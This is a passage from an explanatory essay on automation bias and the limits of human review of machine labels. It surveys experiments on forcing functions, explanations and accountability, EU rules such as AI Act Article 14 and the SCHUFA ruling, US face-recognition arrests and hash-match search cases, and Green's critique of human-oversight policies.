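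A platform can also decide separately whether to report someone and whether to ban them permanently. It might report a doubtful picture and suspend the account while the police investigate, since a delay could endanger a child. If the police examine the evidence and find no crime, there is much less reason to keep the account closed. Google could have restored Mark's account at that point without reducing the number of pictures of real abuse that its classifier flagged.

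## Safeguards that have been tested and rules that require human judgement

An appeal or a police investigation can correct a wrong label only after someone has acted on it. Researchers have tried to help the first reviewer catch more errors by changing when the reviewer sees the machine's answer, how the screen presents it and what the reviewer knows about automation bias. Some laws and court rulings require people to check machine labels, and these experiments help show which requirements are likely to work.

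### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some hospitals make doctors complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements and push people to think them through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

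Each worker tried two randomly chosen designs. Some showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. The forcing designs either made people answer before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove. Its last row is an estimate based on the other two rows and on the AI being right on nine of every 12 questions that counted.

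| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Where the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people copied its mistake in 64% of answers if they saw its suggestion immediately and in 48% with a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and accuracy with each stayed below the 49% people achieved without AI.

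Forcing people to think didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference, and it could be due to chance. If that estimate is accurate, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. It would help in a queue where many flags are false, but not in one where 95% are correct.

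Forcing also helped workers who enjoy demanding mental tasks more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of these workers who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Workers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more or trusted its AI more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses review software based on staff preference may therefore pick the version that lets the most errors through.

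A 30-second delay for each of 10,000 flags would also add 83 hours of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which extends the idea to writing with AI, warns that too much friction can reduce performance or trust.

People who answer before seeing the machine's label may still change their answer. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed altered AI ratings almost as often when they had given their own rating first as when they had not. But recording the first answer lets an organisation measure how often reviewers switch to the machine's label and, if the correct label is later established, how often they were wrong to switch.

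### Explaining the machine's answer

Another common proposal is to display reasons alongside the machine's answers, so that reviewers can spot bad reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes experiments with more than 1,500 online workers on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission test questions. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

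On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

Explanations raised accuracy on the beer reviews and the admission test when the AI was right, but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Forced reflection seems to do the opposite. A moderator reviewing mostly false flags could do worse if each one came with a persuasive reason. But on the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help, and may have learned to rely on it less.

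The researchers also tried showing people an argument for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who suspects that an answer is wrong still has to find the right one. But in the Digital Services Act reporting experiment, people who saw arguments for several legal categories without a recommendation made far fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong.

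Some workers set their own thresholds, and one accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. This rule made sense for the reviews because the researchers had adjusted the confidence scores to reflect how often the AI was right. A similarity score from a police face search may not reflect how often a match is correct, so a detective who follows the same rule could be badly misled. The workers also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which moderators and detectives seldom do.

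### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka tested several simpler measures on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The students flew simulated flights like those in the earlier experiment, and the computer aid again gave six wrong instructions.

Students who learned only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones per student or pair. Those who learned that they must check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group also learned what automation bias is and which two kinds of error it causes. This group followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group, but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

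The word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction for half of the students. It made no significant difference, perhaps because a constant reminder doesn't indicate which instructions are wrong. Warnings on police face-search reports can have the same weakness. The report that led Detroit detectives to Robert Williams carried a printed warning that it was not probable cause for an arrest.

Pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. But the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, and only the first could press the buttons, so each pair shared one task instead of making two separate judgements. The sample may also have been too small to detect a small benefit from the second person.

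Training was the only measure in this experiment that worked. It is inexpensive, but Skitka tested students right after the training and did not report whether trained students also rejected more correct instructions. Experience is a poor substitute for training, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice alone does not stop experts or beginners from monitoring automation badly.

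### Making reviewers accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Mosier and colleagues found, however, that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports this link among both students and commercial pilots, along with fewer errors among people who felt accountable. The link doesn't establish that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

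In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to try to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability may therefore help most when the aid is less reliable.

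The mistakes people are held accountable for can affect their judgement. A moderator whose manager counts only missed child abuse has a reason to confirm every doubtful flag. Legal worries put similar pressure on two of Kim's radiologists. A manager who wants careful judgement would have to check samples of both confirmed and rejected flags, and count wrong confirmations as well as wrong rejections.

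### Hidden scores, shuffled lists and planted errors

A police force could hide the scores in a face search and shuffle the candidates, so that the examiner doesn't know which face the software ranked first. The studies by Dror's group and by Stewart and Kukucka support trying this, but they tested the influence of scores and list order, not whether hiding scores and shuffling candidates makes decisions more accurate.

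Both measures discard information that may be correct. Suppose that when the culprit is on the candidate list, the software ranks him first 80% of the time. An examiner recognises him 90% of the time when he is first and 80% of the time when he is lower down. With the ranked list, the examiner recognises him 88% of the time overall. If the software shuffles eight candidates, he is first only one time in eight, and the overall figure falls to 81%. But when the culprit isn't on the list, shuffling stops his closest look-alike from getting extra attention by always appearing first. The force could keep both advantages by recording the examiner's opinion of each face before revealing the scores.

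A platform can also plant flags it knows to be false and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags. Two findings suggest that planted errors won't make reviewers more careful unless reviewers are told which ones they missed. Beck's participants received no feedback, and early errors didn't affect how they treated later suggestions. In visual search, bursts of targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. A reviewer who meets many planted errors in a queue where 99% of real flags are correct may likewise begin to reject correct ones.

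Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring deference. Suppose a reviewer confirms 70 of 200 planted false flags, or 35%, but wrongly condemns only 5% of similar unlabelled pictures. By the same calculation as in the face-matching experiments, the reviewer defers in about 32% of cases. The platform must make sure that nobody acts on a planted flag. Discord's accidental bans show the risk, since they took effect even though staff had apparently cleared the pictures.

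### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much (which the law calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output. The law's list of high-risk uses includes many police and border systems but not ordinary content moderation.

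These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Skitka's results support the duty on awareness, since learning about automation bias reduced one kind of error by a third. They also suggest that developers will achieve little by only putting a warning on the screen. Article 14 doesn't specify how to raise awareness. A separate duty requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, but it doesn't require them to test whether the training worked.

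Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people in camera footage by searching a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, so the check may be missing where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

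The word "separately" matters because a second examiner who knows the first one's verdict is likely to be swayed by it. Article 14 doesn't require the second examiner to be unaware of the first verdict or the software's score. Even two examiners who work in isolation may make the same mistake about a close look-alike. Skitka's pairs are weak evidence against the rule because they didn't verify anything separately. A fairer test would compare how one examiner, two who confer and two who work apart judge planted false matches.

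### Appeals and scores in EU law

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, which now applies to platforms, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids platforms from making those decisions by automated means alone. This rule covers only appeals, so software can still make the original decision without human review.

The Colombian cartoon supports such a rule, because nearly all the appeals against its removal succeeded. Google's refusals to restore Mark's account show the rule's limits, since a platform can involve a person and still reject good evidence. The rule doesn't require reviewers to judge the post before seeing the original decision, and researchers have not tested how much knowing that decision influences people who handle appeals. "Supervision" could also mean little more than spot checks on a system that drafts the answers. In June 2026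 the Oversight Board objected to appeals that repeat an automated process with the same inputs, and adding a nominal supervisor would not fix that problem.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and significantly affect somebody. Organisations can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result, but a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

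The court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and the lender might not know. When the restriction applies, an automated decision is lawful only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

By the same reasoning, a company that sells risk scores for platform accounts might itself be making decisions about the account holders if platforms nearly always follow its scores. The ruling concerned credit and contracts, so it is uncertain how far it applies elsewhere. A separate EU directive covers police work.

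Courts will also need a way to establish that somebody draws strongly on a score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. But high agreement doesn't prove reliance, because a lender who ignored the score and judged each application well would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. Comparing the lender's decisions with and without the score would show whether the lender relies on it.

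### Arrests after a face match in the United States

The United States has no comparable national law on police use of face recognition, so much depends on local rules and lawsuits. In June 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, train its officers in the risks of face recognition and audit the cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold the line-up. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

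Independent evidence can be far more informative than a line-up. In the earlier example, a witness's choice raised the chance that a suspect found by software was guilty only from 10% to 13%. Phone records might place 90% of culprits near the crime, but only 1% of innocent look-alikes. If they placed this suspect there, the chance that he was guilty would rise from 10% to 91%.

The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on officers getting better at comparing faces. But nobody has measured whether it reduces wrongful arrests. Known cases are too rare for a quick comparison, and the Detroit arrest that Crutchfield is suing over happened five months before the settlement.

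A federal ruling in Kentucky came close to making corroboration of AI conclusions a constitutional requirement for arrests. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for suspected cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime, according to ID Tech.

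The ruling came early in the case, on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused him, for now, qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that Osorio did not show such a violation. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, and an appeal court could reverse it.

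The judge also saw "good reason" to think the court that issued the warrant would have refused if Detective Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who reads only that police have identified a suspect can't tell that the identification came from software. In his lawsuit, Robert Dillon similarly complains that evidence was missing from a warrant application. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey legislative committee has backed a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

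Florence already had a policy that treated face matches only as leads, and the lawsuit alleges that the detective didn't investigate properly. If that is true, the policy failed in the same way as the reminder to "Verify". The threat of a lawsuit makes officers personally accountable, but the experiments on accountability give only mixed evidence that this would change how they work.

### Opening a file after a hash match

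Courts also disagree about when an officer may look at a file that software has flagged without getting a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. It doesn't restrict private companies, and police may usually repeat a company's search if they don't go much further. If Google's software matches an email attachment to a known abuse image and no employee opens the attachment, it is unclear whether an officer who opens it is repeating Google's search or making a new one.

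| Case | Federal appeal court | Could police open the file without a warrant? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddick (2018) | Fifth Circuit | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| Miller (2020) | Sixth Circuit | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| Wilson (2021) | Ninth Circuit | No | Conviction overturned |
| Maher (2024) | Second Circuit | No | Conviction upheld because police had acted in good faith |

In *Reddick*, Microsoft's software had matched files that a user uploaded to its storage service. The court thought that opening the files merely confirmed what the match had already revealed, and compared opening them to running a chemical test on suspected drugs. In *Miller*, the court decided that Google's match made it virtually certain that the files contained the same images an employee had viewed before, partly because Miller had not challenged the evidence that the technology was reliable.

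The *Wilson* court reasoned that Google had only labelled the four attachments as belonging to a broad category of abuse, but the officer who opened them learned exactly what they showed and used this to get a warrant. The court also refused to treat a Google employee's earlier look at another copy as a search of Wilson's own files. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same files in a separate prosecution of Wilson. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit largely agreed with the reasoning in *Wilson* but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had reasonably believed they were following the law.

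The audit of NCMEC's hash list gives some support to the view in *Miller*, because moderators found only one error in about 9,000 entries. But Google keeps its own hash bank, so this rate may not apply to it. Reliability also depends on the type of matching, because similarity matching can produce mistakes like Discord's. A classifier's flag on a new photograph is weaker evidence still, because nobody has looked at that picture or a copy of it. A court that accepts an unchecked hash match therefore has no reason to accept an unchecked classifier flag on the same terms.

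The warrant requirement protects privacy more than accuracy. A judge reviewing the application sees the report of the match but not the picture, so the judge can't notice that a cartoon or a chessboard was put in the wrong category, though the officer who opens the file can. In the Second and Ninth Circuits, platforms that want police to act quickly have a reason to get an employee to open each file before reporting it. This adds a human check but requires more employees to look at images of abuse.

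### Green's objection to human oversight

Many of these rules assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes, an assumption Green (2021) challenges in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He found three approaches in 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human review. Washington State, for instance, lets agencies use face recognition for important decisions if those decisions receive meaningful human review, but none of the policies he surveyed defined the term.

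According to Green, most research suggests that people can't do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and sometimes trust a system more because its output comes with an explanation. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants that are based on risk scores, and several studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

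Green also argues that ineffective oversight can do harm. A legislature may approve a flawed system because a person will supervise it, and when the system fails, the agency can blame that person instead of the managers who bought it. Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they don't trust it without frequent human corrections.

Green illustrates this with a 2016 Wisconsin ruling. The state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one man's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by influencing it, so a score that changes nothing is pointless. This objection is weaker for face recognition in police work, because detectives can use a match to decide whose phone records to request, even if a court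 gives the match no weight as proof.

In his 2026 essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle warns that AI can become an "accountability sink" for police, because officers can't see how it reached an answer and their departments can blame it for their own mistakes. His main example is Angela Lipps's arrest. But no one had to understand the software to clear her, so its secrecy doesn't excuse the poor investigation.

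A good reply to Green's first argument is that poor oversight can still be much better than none. Green cites the early London trials of live face recognition, in which officers judged about three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. But the officers also rejected more than a third of the alerts, and if all of those were false, they caught about half of the system's mistakes. Green also mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. As the earlier calculations showed, even a mediocre reviewer removes many mistakes when most flags are false.

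His evidence also mostly concerns accuracy, but people may want human review for other reasons. A wrongly accused parent, for example, needs someone who will listen to an explanation and has the authority to act on it. That is a reason to keep human appeals even if reviewers make few corrections on average.

The later SCHUFA ruling partly addresses Green's complaint that organisations can escape the rules on automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. It doesn't address his second argument, because a company can still cite a reviewer who has real discretion but no time to use it. The *Bluesky* and Meta figures on automated labels show that many platform decisions involve no reviewer, so a lack of oversight is a greater risk in those cases than false comfort from it.

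Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that its staff can oversee the system. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the system only after democratic approval. This process could become a formality too, if the people who approve a system defer to the vendor's accuracy figures as readily as a reviewer defers to a score. It would also delay useful systems, not just harmful ones.

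His demand for evidence is nevertheless practical. Before buying a face-recognition system, a police force could give its officers a few hundred test searches with known answers, including many where the culprit is not in the gallery, and publish how often they chose an innocent person. If officers did so in 30% of the searches, for example, the council could decide whether to require independent evidence, as Detroit does, or refuse the purchase.
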